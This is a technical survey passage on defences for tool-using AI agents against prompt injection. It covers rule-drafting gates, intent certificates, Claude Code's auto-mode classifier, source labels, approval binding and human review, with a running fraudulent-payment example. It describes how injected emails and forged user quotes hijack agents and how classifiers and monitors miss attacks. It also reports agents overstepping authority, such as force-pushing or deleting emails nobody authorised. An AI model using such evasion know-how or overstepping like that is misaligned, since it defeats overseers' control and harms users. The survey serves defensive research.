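MetaPermit's designers wrote its rules themselves. In *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a model drafts the rules before deployment:

1. The model reads the tools' specifications and records of legitimate tasks and attacks, then proposes rules.
2. A solver checks the rules against a list of safety requirements.
3. The model revises the rules if the solver finds a violation, if they block legitimate tasks or if they let an attack through.
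4. Administrators review the final rules, and the system freezes them.

Let r be a set of attribute values and v a verdict. D(r) means that r is possible, P(r, v) that the rules give verdict v for r, and A(r, v) that this result meets the safety requirement. The solver looks for a solution to

∃ r, v: D(r) ∧ P(r, v) ∧ ¬A(r, v)

If it finds none, the rules satisfy the requirement for every possible set of values. This check is stronger than testing examples, but it doesn't show that the list of requirements is complete or that the values will be correct when the agent runs.

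Software directly computes most of ActGov's values, such as whether a tool deletes data. A model helps determine four basic attributes, including the role and source of each argument. FIDES instead attaches a source label when a value arrives. For the Norwood call, ActGov's model would have to classify the source of the payee account as a "trusted task artifact" or "untrusted injected content". If it misclassified the attacker's email as a trusted document, a correct rule could allow the payment.

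Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 draft the rules over ten rounds, using half the attack cases from each benchmark, and then tested them on the other half. On AgentDyn, at most 0.7% of attacks succeeded with any of four agent models, compared with 3.6% to 11.1% without a defense. With DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent, the task completion rate without attacks fell from 76.7% to 60.0%. On AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded, and the same model's completion rate fell from 87.8% to 75.5%. With Progent, the completion rate on AgentDojo was higher, at 81.6%, but 0.8% of attacks succeeded.

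Rules from one benchmark worked badly on the other. DeepSeek-v4-pro completed 10.0% of AgentDyn tasks under the rules from AgentDojo, and 22.4% of AgentDojo tasks under the rules from AgentDyn. No attacks succeeded in either test, but the rules also blocked most legitimate work. Only 8 of the 19 published rules apply to both benchmarks. One AgentDyn rule, which looks like a response to a particular attack, stops the agent from checking the bank balance after a payment unless the task requires it. A company would probably have to develop its own rules from its own tasks and attacks.

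Human review may also matter. In a fully automatic version with five rounds and less data, agents completed 53.3% of AgentDyn tasks under rules drafted by DeepSeek-v4-pro and about 30% under rules drafted by two other models. Attack success stayed at or below 0.7%. The automatic version changed several things, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of human review.

### Limits taken only from the user's request

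*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) keeps outside text from affecting how the system interprets a request. A model or another classifier reads only the user's authenticated message and produces an "intent certificate". This short-lived record lists the kinds of action the user asked for, such as reading or deleting, and limits the data they may involve and the effects they may have. The software hides tools that don't fit the certificate and checks each proposed call against it. It turns some riskier calls into drafts for a person to review.

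The agent can make only calls that both the company's standing policy and the certificate allow. A mistaken certificate therefore can't permit anything the policy forbids, but it can still permit more than the user asked for if the policy is broad.

*Trident* (2026) applies a similar restriction to a model that writes the policy for each task. That model receives the user's request, a root policy and the tool definitions, but never tool results. Another model reads the untrusted data and must answer in a format fixed before the call.

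For the Norwood request, a certificate could permit one payment for the October invoice, but it couldn't specify the payee account because the user never gave one. Zhu and Wang acknowledge that when an attack changes the details of an action the user authorized, the system also needs to track where values came from.

In their tests, three open models named the correct kinds of action for 73% to 85% of requests but the correct limits on data for only 18% to 58%. The full system ran no unsafe actions in 198 trials that involved an attack or an ambiguous request. However, it accepted 40 unsafe drafts, which a reviewer might later approve. In 24 of these, the certificate's limits were missing or too weak to stop an inflated amount.

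The absence of unsafe actions is weak evidence of protection, because the system didn't complete any of the 108 legitimate trials without review either. It produced drafts in 36 of them, and in 67 the model's call was malformed. Zhu and Wang didn't run the same models without certificates, so the effect of the certificates is unknown. After seeing the failures, they designed stricter checks on the limits and rescored the trials. These checks rejected all 40 unsafe drafts but accepted only 15 legitimate ones.

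### Whether the attributes fail independently

Ma and colleagues argue that MetaPermit is harder to attack than a direct verdict because an injection has to satisfy every condition of a rule that allows the call. But most of those conditions may already hold, so the difficulty depends on how many attributes currently block the call. Only one blocks the Norwood payment, and changing it from "misaligned" to "aligned" has the same effect as changing a direct verdict from "block" to "allow". Their reasoning is stronger when the attacker wants an unrelated action, such as deleting a file, because the model then has to misjudge both the tool and its arguments.

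Even then, the benefit depends on whether the errors are independent. Suppose that two attributes block a call and that an injection flips each one with probability p. If ρ is the correlation between the two flips, the probability that both flip is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 10%, the attack succeeds 1% of the time if the flips are independent, 4.6% if ρ = 0.4, and 10% if they always occur together, in which case the second attribute adds no protection. MetaPermit's stress test provides no estimate of ρ for the two alignment attributes because neither flipped.

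Some correlation seems likely, since one model chooses all five values from the same text. If an email leads the model to treat the attacker's aim as part of the user's task, both the tool and the arguments will seem appropriate. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) found a similar effect in essay grading. When a model scored several qualities of an essay in one call, a single impression influenced all the scores. Scoring each quality in a separate call halved the effect. Trained human graders may be just as prone to it.

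Using a different model for each attribute would help, but probably less than if the models' errors were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models was equivalent to only about 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Changing the type of judge may not solve the problem either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and specialized decision models.

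*Circuits of LLM Classifiers* (Khalaf, Vithana and colleagues, 2026) treats the models' answers as independent for any one text, because each call uses fresh randomness. Across texts, the answers are correlated, because some texts are harder to classify than others. This matters for attacks because an attacker can choose the text. Suppose that one email in ten always flips both attributes and the other nine never flip either. Each attribute then fails on only 10% of emails, but an attacker who finds an email that flips both succeeds every time.

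These studies measured ordinary mistakes, but attributes may behave differently under attack. In MetaPermit's stress test, the injection lowered the risk value in 16 calls without changing either alignment value, so the attributes don't always fail together.

The safest way to make two attributes independent is to base them on different inputs. A designer could add a sixth attribute to MetaPermit, `account_on_file`, which software sets by comparing the payee account with the supplier file. A new rule, placed before the two that allow calls, would block any payment for which `account_on_file` is false. Even if the attacker's email corrupted all five of the model's values, the payment would still fail unless the attacker had also changed the supplier file.

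## What a reviewer should and should not see

MetaPermit's model reads the attacker's email and the agent's justification before it chooses its five values, so either text could mislead it. Ma and colleagues compared two forms of the model's answer, but a designer can also change what the model reads. Designers have to decide what every reviewer sees, whether the reviewer is a model or a person.

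### What each input adds

| Input | Who writes it | What it shows the reviewer | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's messages | the user | what the user asked for | the request may be vague |
| The bare call | the agent | what will happen | an attacker may have supplied the values |
| The agent's explanation | the agent | why the agent proposes the call | it can argue for a harmful call |
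| Tool results | anyone whose text the tools return | what the agent found | they can contain instructions or false data |
| Source labels | the agent or the software around it | where each value came from | the label may be wrong |

An input the reviewer never receives can't directly influence its verdict, even if the reviewer is an unpredictable model. But an email hidden from the reviewer can still influence the agent and so change the call it proposes. The reviewer may then have to judge a harmful call that looks reasonable.

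### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code originally asked users to approve most commands and file changes, and they accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes a mode that gives most of the decisions to a second model, the classifier. A call goes through these steps:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, run without review. So do edits inside the project's folder, which the user can inspect through version control. The user's narrow allow rules still apply, but auto mode suspends broad ones that would let the agent run any code.
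2. For every other call, software gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It removes the agent's prose, the descriptions attached to calls, and all tool results.
3. The classifier gives a one-word answer on whether to block the call, with instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the answer is yes, the classifier examines the same input again, reasons step by step, and gives a final verdict.
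5. If the verdict is to block, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over. This limits how often an agent can retry until an inconsistent reviewer lets a call through.

Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. An agent might claim that the user implicitly approved a deletion earlier, or that the files are its own. The classifier should judge "what the agent did, not what the agent said". Anthropic also removes tool results, to keep out any instructions an attacker planted in them. The classifier can usually manage without the results. If instructions in a file lead the agent to send passwords to an outside server, the classifier still sees passwords leaving the machine and no request from the user to send them.

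The agent still reads the tool results, so a separate probe scans them first and adds a warning to any that look like an attempt to hijack the agent.

When Anthropic added the agent's prose and the tool results to the classifier's input, the classifier did worse on overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorized. Anthropic's explanation is that a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent's framing less chance to influence the classifier. When given only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic gives no figures for these variants and reports the effect of the two added inputs together, so it is unclear how much of the decline came from the agent's prose.

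The error rates for the chosen design are more precise:

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls from Anthropic employees | benign calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | dangerous calls missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | dangerous calls missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release calls that the first stage flagged. It releases about 95% of the wrongly flagged benign calls, but also about one in nine of the overeager actions that the first stage caught. The 17% figure is uncertain because it comes from few cases. If those cases were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

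Willison remains unconvinced by AI-based protections against prompt injection because they are non-deterministic. His objection applies to the classifier's verdicts but not to the removal of text, which ordinary software does the same way every time.

### Misjudged consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent might force-push, which overwrites the branch's history. The request is related to the action but doesn't authorize it. In other cases, the classifier treated one earlier approval as permission for a similar action. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

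Here the classifier is misreading the user's own words. Hiding those words would make it block legitimate work, so the alternative is a stricter rule about what counts as consent. According to Anthropic's current documentation, a request overrides a block only if it directly and specifically describes the action, so "force-push this branch" authorizes a force-push but "clean up the repo" doesn't. Consent can override only what Anthropic calls soft denials. Hard denials, which by default cover sending data to outsiders, apply whatever the user says, so a misread request can't unlock them, though the classifier still has to recognize that the call would send data out.

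The classifier also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions that the agent loads. Anthropic doesn't let settings files in a project's folder change the classifier's rules, because a repository could then supply its own permissions. But a project's CLAUDE.md is often in the same repository, and anyone who can edit that file can add text that the classifier will read.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that the classifier now receives more facts about its surroundings, including whether a repository is public and, before a command that could discard unsaved work, the state of the files. A push that may be routine in a private repository leaks the code if the repository is public. Anthropic made the changes after Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen,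 the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

This suggests that the March design withheld some useful information, and that software could supply it without letting the agent argue its case. The update also added rules about confidential data, so the extra facts may not explain the whole improvement.

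The same announcement reports that no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode when Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, tested 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. But Anthropic's latest models had an average attack success rate of 0.09% without auto mode, so very few attacks were left for the classifier to stop.

### Paying the bill from bills.txt

Withholding tool results causes more trouble when the user asks the agent to find a value. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says "pay the bill from bills.txt". The agent opens the file, finds an account number it has never used before, and proposes a payment. A reviewer that sees only the request and the call can't check whether that account number is in the file.

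The number could have reached the call in at least four ways:

| Origin of the account number | What a source label adds | What an excerpt adds |
|---|---|---|
| The genuine bill in the file | it came from bills.txt | an ordinary billing line |
| An attacker's email | it came from an email, which the user never mentioned | no further evidence needed |
| An instruction that an attacker added to the file | it came from bills.txt | an order to use a different account |
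| A forged bill in the file | it came from bills.txt | an ordinary billing line |

Without labels or excerpts, all four cases look the same to the reviewer unless the number itself is suspicious. The limit that Fei and colleagues proved then applies, so a reviewer that allows the genuine payment must allow the other three equally often. The reviewer could block every payment to an account the user didn't type, but then nobody could ask an agent to pay a bill from a file.

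Anthropic accepts this limitation for auto mode. If the user never named a job on a computing cluster, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's identifier or made it up. For coding, this is often tolerable because the user can reply with the exact name. But a manager who delegates invoices wants to avoid typing account numbers.

A source label exposes the email and an excerpt exposes the added instruction, but Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that neither exposes the forged bill. Detecting the forgery requires a record from outside the file, such as the supplier file in the Norwood case.

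### Source labels and short excerpts

Agent-Sentry gives its model judge both labels and excerpts, but uses the judge only when two cheaper checks can't decide:

1. A classifier trained on earlier runs looks at the order of the calls and the source of each argument. It doesn't interpret the retrieved text. It returns "allow", "block" or "ambiguous".
2. For an ambiguous call, software checks sensitive values, such as recipients and account numbers. It allows the call if they appeared in earlier legitimate runs and come from trusted sources.
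3. The judge decides the remaining cases. It sees the user's request, the proposed call, the source of each argument, a few earlier calls, and a short excerpt of each untrusted text that supplied a value.

The judge is instructed to treat the excerpts as data, and any command or claim of authority inside them as a sign of attack. It should allow a value from ordinary content, such as a billing line, and block one from a passage that contains commands.

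Sequeira and colleagues tested the system on 5,380 recorded runs. It allowed 96.4% of the legitimate runs and blocked 96.8% of the attacks. Only 3.1% of decisions reached the judge, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the judge works. On its own, with carefully tuned instructions, the judge allowed 98.0% of legitimate runs and blocked 95.4% of attacks. With untuned instructions, the same model allowed only 82.0% of legitimate runs and blocked only 75.5% of attacks. Sequeira and colleagues therefore warn against relying on such a judge as the only defense.

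The system did worse on the original AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks, where users often refer to a file for the account and amount, as in the bills.txt request. After training on the larger benchmark, it allowed 64.4% of legitimate runs and blocked 90.9% of attacks. The paper's abstract reports 95.1% and 94.3% for these tasks, but those figures are for a version that used hand-designed rules in the first step. The researchers also fitted and tested that version on the same runs. On runs not used for fitting, it allowed 87.1% of legitimate runs and blocked 93.2% of attacks.

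Agent-Sentry's labels also have a weakness, because the agent itself reports where each value came from. Each label is therefore another statement by the agent, like the explanation that Anthropic removes. Software checks some of these reports, for example by searching the named source for the value. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that these checks reduce but do not eliminate the dependence on the agent's honesty.

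Software can produce the labels instead. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes a judge that receives one of three labels for each argument: "user" if the value appears word for word in the request, the name of a tool if the value was in that tool's output, and "model" if it was in neither. The judge can also receive an excerpt of up to 400 characters from the source. The operator controls the tool description that the judge reads, so a server can't influence the judge with a poisoned description. If the judge is unsure about a call that changes something, it must refuse.

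A 400-character excerpt is much shorter than an inbox, but by the earlier estimate for the justification, it could carry about 2,600 bits, which is ample room for a persuasive sentence. Excerpts therefore reduce the attacker's access to the judge but don't eliminate it.

### Judging a permission without seeing the values

ToolFence's main design rarely needs a judge to read a concrete call. Before the agent sees any outside data, a model turns the user's request into a set of permissions. Each permission specifies a tool, the number of times the agent may use it, and a condition for each sensitive argument. The condition may require the argument's value to match one in the request or in a trusted record, or to come from the output of a named source. For the bills.txt request, the permission could allow one payment, with the account and amount taken from that file. Ordinary software then checks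 each call's values against the permission.

When the agent needs a permission that the first model didn't foresee, a second judge decides whether to add it. In the prompt that Li and colleagues publish, this judge sees the user's request, the tool, the tool's effect, and the required source of each argument, but not the arguments' values. It can approve "a payment whose recipient comes from bills.txt" without seeing the account number or any of the file's text, so an attacker can't persuade it by planting text in the file.

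Li and colleagues removed parts of the system to see what each one contributed. They used Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, in attacks that planted text in tool results or in the agent's memory:

| Version | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack | Judge calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 45.4% | 40.1% | 0 |
| A judge reviews every call | 7.0% | 42.0% | 2.8 |
| Full ToolFence | 5.1% | 44.3% | 0.9 |
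| ToolFence without checks on values | 24.0% | 45.0% | 0.7 |
| ToolFence without added permissions | 4.8% | 35.8% | 0 |

The judge that reviewed every call did almost as well as the full system but took about twice as long to run. Within ToolFence, most of the security came from comparing exact values, which involves no judgment. The judge mainly helped by letting the agent finish tasks that the original permissions would have stopped.

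On AgentDojo, with Qwen3-max as the agent, ToolFence reduced attack success from 21.2% to 0%, while the completion rate without attacks fell only from 66.3% to 64.3%. It did much worse on AgentLAB, a benchmark whose attacks spread their text over several emails, files and calendar entries, and 29.4% of attacks still succeeded against the same model. The judge doesn't see this text, but the text can influence the request for permission that the judge reviews. According to Li and colleagues, it can make a harmful step look like a necessary part of the task, and the judge may then grant too broad a permission.

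A condition on the source also can't catch everything in the bills.txt case. It would stop an account number that came from an email. But if an attacker has added a number to the file, the payment would probably pass, because that number did come from the file.

### Chrome's metadata-only reviewer

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the User Alignment Critic, a separate Gemini model that checks each action after Chrome's agent has planned it. The critic vetoes any action that doesn't serve the user's goal. The agent can then revise its plan, and after repeated failures it can return control to the user. The critic sees only metadata about the action, so that web pages can't poison it directly. A later account by Google Cloud describes the same restriction.

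Parker argues that the critic has less context but also a simpler job, because it only approves or rejects. But that decision can still be hard. To judge a payment to a new account, such as the bills.txt payment, the critic would need the same missing information as any other reviewer.

The protection also depends on which metadata the critic receives, and Parker doesn't list the fields. A description of a click would naturally include the button's label, which the website's owner writes. Parker excludes only "unfiltered" web content, so some filtered page text could still reach the critic. Neither account reports an error rate.

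Before Chrome's agent completes a purchase, it tries to get the user's permission or asks the user to take the final step. Software also checks a fixed list and requires confirmation before the agent opens certain sensitive sites, such as those for banking.

### People who approve calls

A human reviewer can also receive the wrong inputs. If an approval dialog for the Norwood payment displays the agent's own summary, the manager might read "Pay Norwood's October invoice, bank details updated, approved by finance". The manager would then be approving the payment based on a summary that omits the account number the bank will use.

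Even when people see the actual command, they often approve it without much thought. By August 2026, Claude Code users were approving 97% of permission prompts. In a study commissioned by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study, but not which behavior it measured. The dangerous command never ran, even if a tester approved it.

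| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89%. Having the testers review what the classifier allowed would have raised the combined rate only to 89.6%. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

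The study has limits that favor the classifier. The testers weren't working on their own code, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands each side blocked in this test. The result applies to people clicking through a long series of prompts, and a careful reviewer with one important decision might do much better. When Claude Code presents whole plans for approval, users reject 39% of them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

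Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety software had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

An operator can reserve people's attention for the tool calls that matter most. In Claude Code, a user can write a rule that forces a prompt for certain commands even in auto mode. These rules match the command's text, so an unusually written `git push` can avoid the prompt. A rule for a payment tool with typed arguments would be more dependable.

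### Binding an approval to exact parameters

Banks have had to solve a similar problem, because malware on a customer's computer could display one payment and send another. Since September 2019, EU rules under Commission Delegated Regulation 2018/389 have required "dynamic linking" for many electronic payments. The customer must see the amount and the payee. Approving the payment produces an authentication code specific to both, so changing either one makes the code invalid.

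The software around an agent could apply the same principle to any tool call:

1. The decision point parses and normalizes the call.
2. It builds the approval dialog from the resulting values and leaves out the agent's prose.
3. It adds relevant facts from trusted records, such as whether the payee account matches the supplier file.
4. When the person approves, it computes a message authentication code over the tool's name, every argument, the approver's identity, an expiry time and a number that it never reuses.
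5. Just before execution, the enforcement point computes the code again from the call that it is about to run. It runs the call only if the codes match and nobody has used the approval before.

If a hijacked agent changes the account after the manager clicks "approve", the codes no longer match and the payment stops. The monitor in *Agenra* likewise requires an unused approval for the exact call being made. The EU payment rules tie the code only to the amount and the payee, but an agent's call can be dangerous in other ways, so the code should cover every argument.

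Binding guarantees that the approved call is the one that runs, but the person may still approve a bad call. The testers in Anthropic's study saw the dangerous command, and most approved it. An account number is even harder to judge, since few people would recognize Norwood's. The comparison in step 3 therefore matters more than the number. A dialog that reads "1,200 EUR to an account that is not on file for Norwood" gives the manager a reason to stop.

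Some calls, such as long shell commands, are hard to understand from their parameters alone, so a person may need a description. Software that parses the command could write part of the description. A separate model could write the rest if it received only the command and not the agent's reasons for running it. The agent's justification can stay in the log for the accountant.

The EU rules also let banks skip this authentication for payees a customer has put on a trusted list. A company could do the same by letting its agent pay accounts in the supplier file without a prompt, up to a limit. The manager would then see a dialog only for unusual payments, and would be less likely to approve the Norwood fraud out of habit.

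## Whether free text can be excluded entirely

Even with the agent's prose removed, an approval dialog for the Norwood payment rests on free text, because the user asked for the payment in a sentence. The argument for keeping all free text out of the decision has four premises:

1. Attackers can influence free text.
2. A decision that reads free text gives the text's author influence over the outcome.
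3. No filter reliably removes that influence.
4. The facts that a decision needs are available in structured form, such as account numbers, approval records and source labels.

If all of these conditions hold, a decision point should ignore free text, and loses nothing by doing so. If only the last one fails, excluding free text might still be safe, but it would stop agents from doing much of their work.

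### Text that attackers can't write

Attackers can write emails, web pages and tool descriptions, but the threat model assumes they can't write the user's messages or the company's policy. The premise that attackers can write free text is therefore too broad. It also isn't specific to free text, since an attacker can choose an account number as easily as a sentence.

Language models are bad at telling which text comes from the user. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) tested an email assistant, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose user had authorized it only to read and summarize. An attacking model wrote emails meant to make the assistant send a reply, and revised them up to 15 times. It succeeded in 96.7% of cases, compared with 0.67% for unrevised emails. Its most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it in the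 email thread, which the assistant then treated as the user's instruction. The same emails worked on three other models between 63.3% and 92.6% of the time. Newer models may do better, but software that labels text by its source doesn't need to judge the quotation, because it labels the whole email as coming from the mailbox rather than the user.

### Influence without wrongdoing

The premise about influence follows almost directly from the definition of noninterference, because there is no point in reading text that can never change the outcome. But influence isn't always improper. *APEX* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay Alice but doesn't provide her account number. The agent has to read the number from a tool, so outside data determines where the money goes, but the user has still authorized the payment.

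It also matters whether the text leads to an allow or a block. An email that causes the decision point to block a payment has affected the outcome, but its author hasn't received any money.

### What filters leave behind

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) contains a theorem about systems in which a model receives trusted instructions and untrusted content as one stream of tokens. If the system separates commands from data using only that content and the model's computation, some attacker's text will pass as a command with non-zero probability. The result is weak because one success in a billion attempts would satisfy it.

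The practical argument against filters is stronger. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a failure rate of a few percent may be acceptable for content quality but not for irreversible actions, because an attacker can try again.

False claims are especially hard to filter. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. In one pair, about a supplier agreement, only one email claimed that company rules had already authorized the assistant to send acknowledgments. Two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard filter scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the emails apart, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. Meta trained these filters to detect phrases such as "ignore all instructions", so the test shows a gap in their coverage more than a failure at the task Meta trained them for. A better filter could learn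 to detect claims of authority, but a theorem that Fei and colleagues proved for text-only systems implies that it couldn't tell a true claim from a perfect imitation.

### Facts that no record contains

The premise that structured facts are enough is the hardest to defend. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, argue that many security decisions depend on context too varied to capture in rules. Theirs is a position paper and reports no experiments, but it gives concrete examples. In one, a user asks an agent to plot last week's sales from a billing service. The service replies that the address `/v1/invoices` no longer exists, and the agent proposes to use `/v2/invoices/search`. Software can detect the change but can't easily determine whether the new address is the proper replacement or a riskier source of data.

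They also criticize a fixed rule that CaMeL uses for payments, which requires the recipient to come from the user's request. Like a ban on accounts that the user didn't type, it would block a request such as "Please pay the bill from xyz@abc.com". If the user asks the agent to pay Joe back for a bouquet, the rule accepts Joe but doesn't check the amount, so an attacker could inflate the price on a web page that the agent consults. The bouquet example shows only that this rule is incomplete, since a designer could add a check on the amount. The bill example is a better objection because the user deliberately left the details to a document.

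How much this matters depends on the decision:

| Task | Fact needed | Where software could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Pay Norwood's invoice | Norwood's account | the supplier file |
| Process a travel refund | the department head's approval | an approval system, if the head uses one |
| Switch to a new billing address | that it replaces the old one | the provider's documentation, usually prose |
| Fix a crashing service | which logs and files are relevant | nowhere until the agent investigates |
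| Summarize "urgent" emails | what the user considers urgent | only from the user |

In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's example, an email says that the department head has approved a refund. A system that ignores all such claims will also ignore the true ones. But a company can require the head to record approvals where software can look them up. The system can then check the approval without relying on the email, though recording it takes some extra work.

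Companies can't exclude free text for every task. For the billing address, an administrator could allow read-only requests to any address on the provider's domain. That rule needs no free text, but it allows more than the task requires. The alternatives are to let a model judge the change or to ask a person. Xiang and colleagues point out that even a perfect model would have to ask a person about the urgent emails.

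Tests may understate this problem. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks reportedly require the agent to revise its plan or policy along the way, so fixed rules do better there than they would in less predictable work. The lower completion rates on AgentDyn also suggest that AgentDojo understates the problem.

### Constrained model judgment

Xiang and colleagues would use a model for decisions that rules can't make. Software would first convert web pages and tool results into a structured record of the steps so far and the proposed change to the plan. The model would see only that record and judge only whether the user's task justifies the change.

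They also propose two safeguards that a model prepares before it sees the outside text. The model could predict whether a source should contain instructions, as a software library's "get started" page should. If it predicts none, software rejects any that turn up. The model could also write a program to check a single step. If the step is to find a company's fourth-quarter revenue, the program would accept only a number from the right cell of the right table and ignore every paragraph on the page.

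The checking program is the safer of these ideas, because it's ordinary code by the time the attacker's text arrives. The structured record is less secure than it sounds, because a proposed change such as "install library X" still contains a name that an attacker may have chosen. A short name leaves little room for persuasion, but it also gives the model little evidence about whether the library is malicious. Xiang and colleagues accept that using a learned judge rules out a complete formal guarantee. They aim to make easy attacks fail, so that attackers have to use harder ones.

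### Security as a relation to context

Siu and colleagues make a more general case for context. They define security as a relation between an action and its context, so no action is secure or insecure in itself. The context includes the user's request, the earlier actions and results, the agent's memory, the state of the environment, the authenticated sources, and a graph of who may access what. An action is secure if it meets four conditions:

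- **Task alignment:** the user's goal is permissible, and the agent's actions so far serve it.
- **Action alignment:** this particular action serves the goal.
- **Source authorization:** the instructions behind the action came from authenticated sources.
- **Data isolation:** information flows only where the permissions allow.

Siu and colleagues describe ideal functions that would answer each question, such as which input caused an action, and acknowledge that real systems can only approximate them. They argue that a defense that omits any of the conditions can't distinguish some attacks from legitimate requests with identical wording.

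Their formula exempts an action from source authorization if it serves the user's goal, so that an agent can use the oven temperature given in an online recipe. But action alignment already requires every action to serve the goal, so the source condition never blocks anything that the other conditions would allow. It is useful only if the exception is narrowed or removed. The exception also contradicts one of their own examples, in which an instruction on a recipe page specifies which payment method a shopping agent should use. They count that as a violation even though the purchase serves the user's goal. The Norwood fraud is similar, because a payment to the attacker can look like a payment of the invoice.

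The framework establishes that a decision needs the user's goal, which usually exists only in the user's words. Someone who favors exclusion can accept this because the user's request, though free text, comes from someone entitled to authorize the task, so reading it gives nobody a power they lacked. The rule would then exclude only text whose author has no right to authorize the action. Fei and colleagues' gate works this way, because its policy model receives only the user's authenticated messages. Li and colleagues' judge prompt for ToolFence likewise includes the rule that untrusted content can never authorize a new target.

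A person's statement should count only toward actions that person has the right to authorize. The user may ask for Norwood's invoice to be paid, but if only finance can approve a change of bank account, the user's statement that finance has approved it shouldn't count. The billing address is still a problem under this rule, because the provider knows which address is correct but has no right to decide what the company's agent may do.

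### Verified rules and estimated intent

A decision point with access to the user's exact words can still misjudge what the user wants. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, argue that systems can estimate intent but never verify it, because nobody can observe the user's state of mind. They contrast this with whether an action follows the rules, for example by staying under a budget, which has a definite answer that software can confirm afterward. Later feedback is poor evidence of intent, since people judge a decision partly by how it turned out and may tolerate a result they never asked for.

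They therefore want systems to report a pass or fail for the rules and, separately, an openly uncertain score for intent. Less reversible actions should require a higher score. They criticize the name of Verifiable Intent, a standard from Mastercard and Google that cryptographically binds limits such as the amount, merchant and time window. They consider the engineering sound but think the name suggests that cryptography has also settled what the buyer wanted.

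Separate reports are a good idea because a single "approved" doesn't show which part is certain. Strictly speaking, intent can never be verified, but this is less serious than it sounds. If the user types an account number and an amount, software can check the payment against both, which leaves little uncertainty about the user's intent. Calibration is a harder problem for Bhatia and Neuman. Without a record of users' true intentions, nobody can confirm that scores of 90% are right nine times out of ten.

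Like the confidence scores attached to inferred attributes, an intent score is only as trustworthy as the text it is based on. A low score could reasonably block a payment that passes the rules, but a high score should never allow one that fails them.

### Justification proofs

The agent's justification for the Norwood payment is a sentence that nobody can check. He and Yu (2026), in *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, propose a "justification proof" instead, and state explicitly that it isn't a natural-language explanation. It is a structured record with five fields, which for Norwood could contain the following:

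| Field | Possible content for Norwood |
|---|---|
| Proposed change | pay invoice 4471 |
| Context at the time | the supplier's account, the amount owed, the invoice's status |
| Policies applied | version 12 of the payment policy |
| Risk assessment | medium, needs three approvals |
| Limit of authority | one payment of 1,200 euros within five minutes |

The agent submits only the proposed change. Separate software fills in the rest of the record from company systems, and several independent evaluators then examine the same record. If enough of them approve, the system issues a temporary credential that can't exceed the stated limit. A claim such as "approved by finance" can appear in the record only as a reference to an actual approval.

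He and Yu built a prototype for cloud operations such as shutting down a server. It replaces the vague claim that a server "appears unused" with data on the server's traffic and dependencies. They tested it on 10,000 simulated requests, of which 2,400 were unsafe. They say that perfect scores on some measures would show only that the software enforces its design in a controlled setting. The design assumes that the recorded context matches reality, and an approved action can still be a mistake.

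Despite its name, the record proves nothing about the user's intent. For example, none of its five fields shows whether the user wanted this invoice paid today. The record covers the half of Bhatia and Neuman's report that software can verify. It suits server management because most of the relevant facts there already exist as data.

### Agents that exceed their authority without an attack

Excluding an attacker's text doesn't help when the agent oversteps by itself. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Emily, who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent makes its suggestions but also deletes some of the emails. They are only promotions, but Emily hasn't authorized any deletions.

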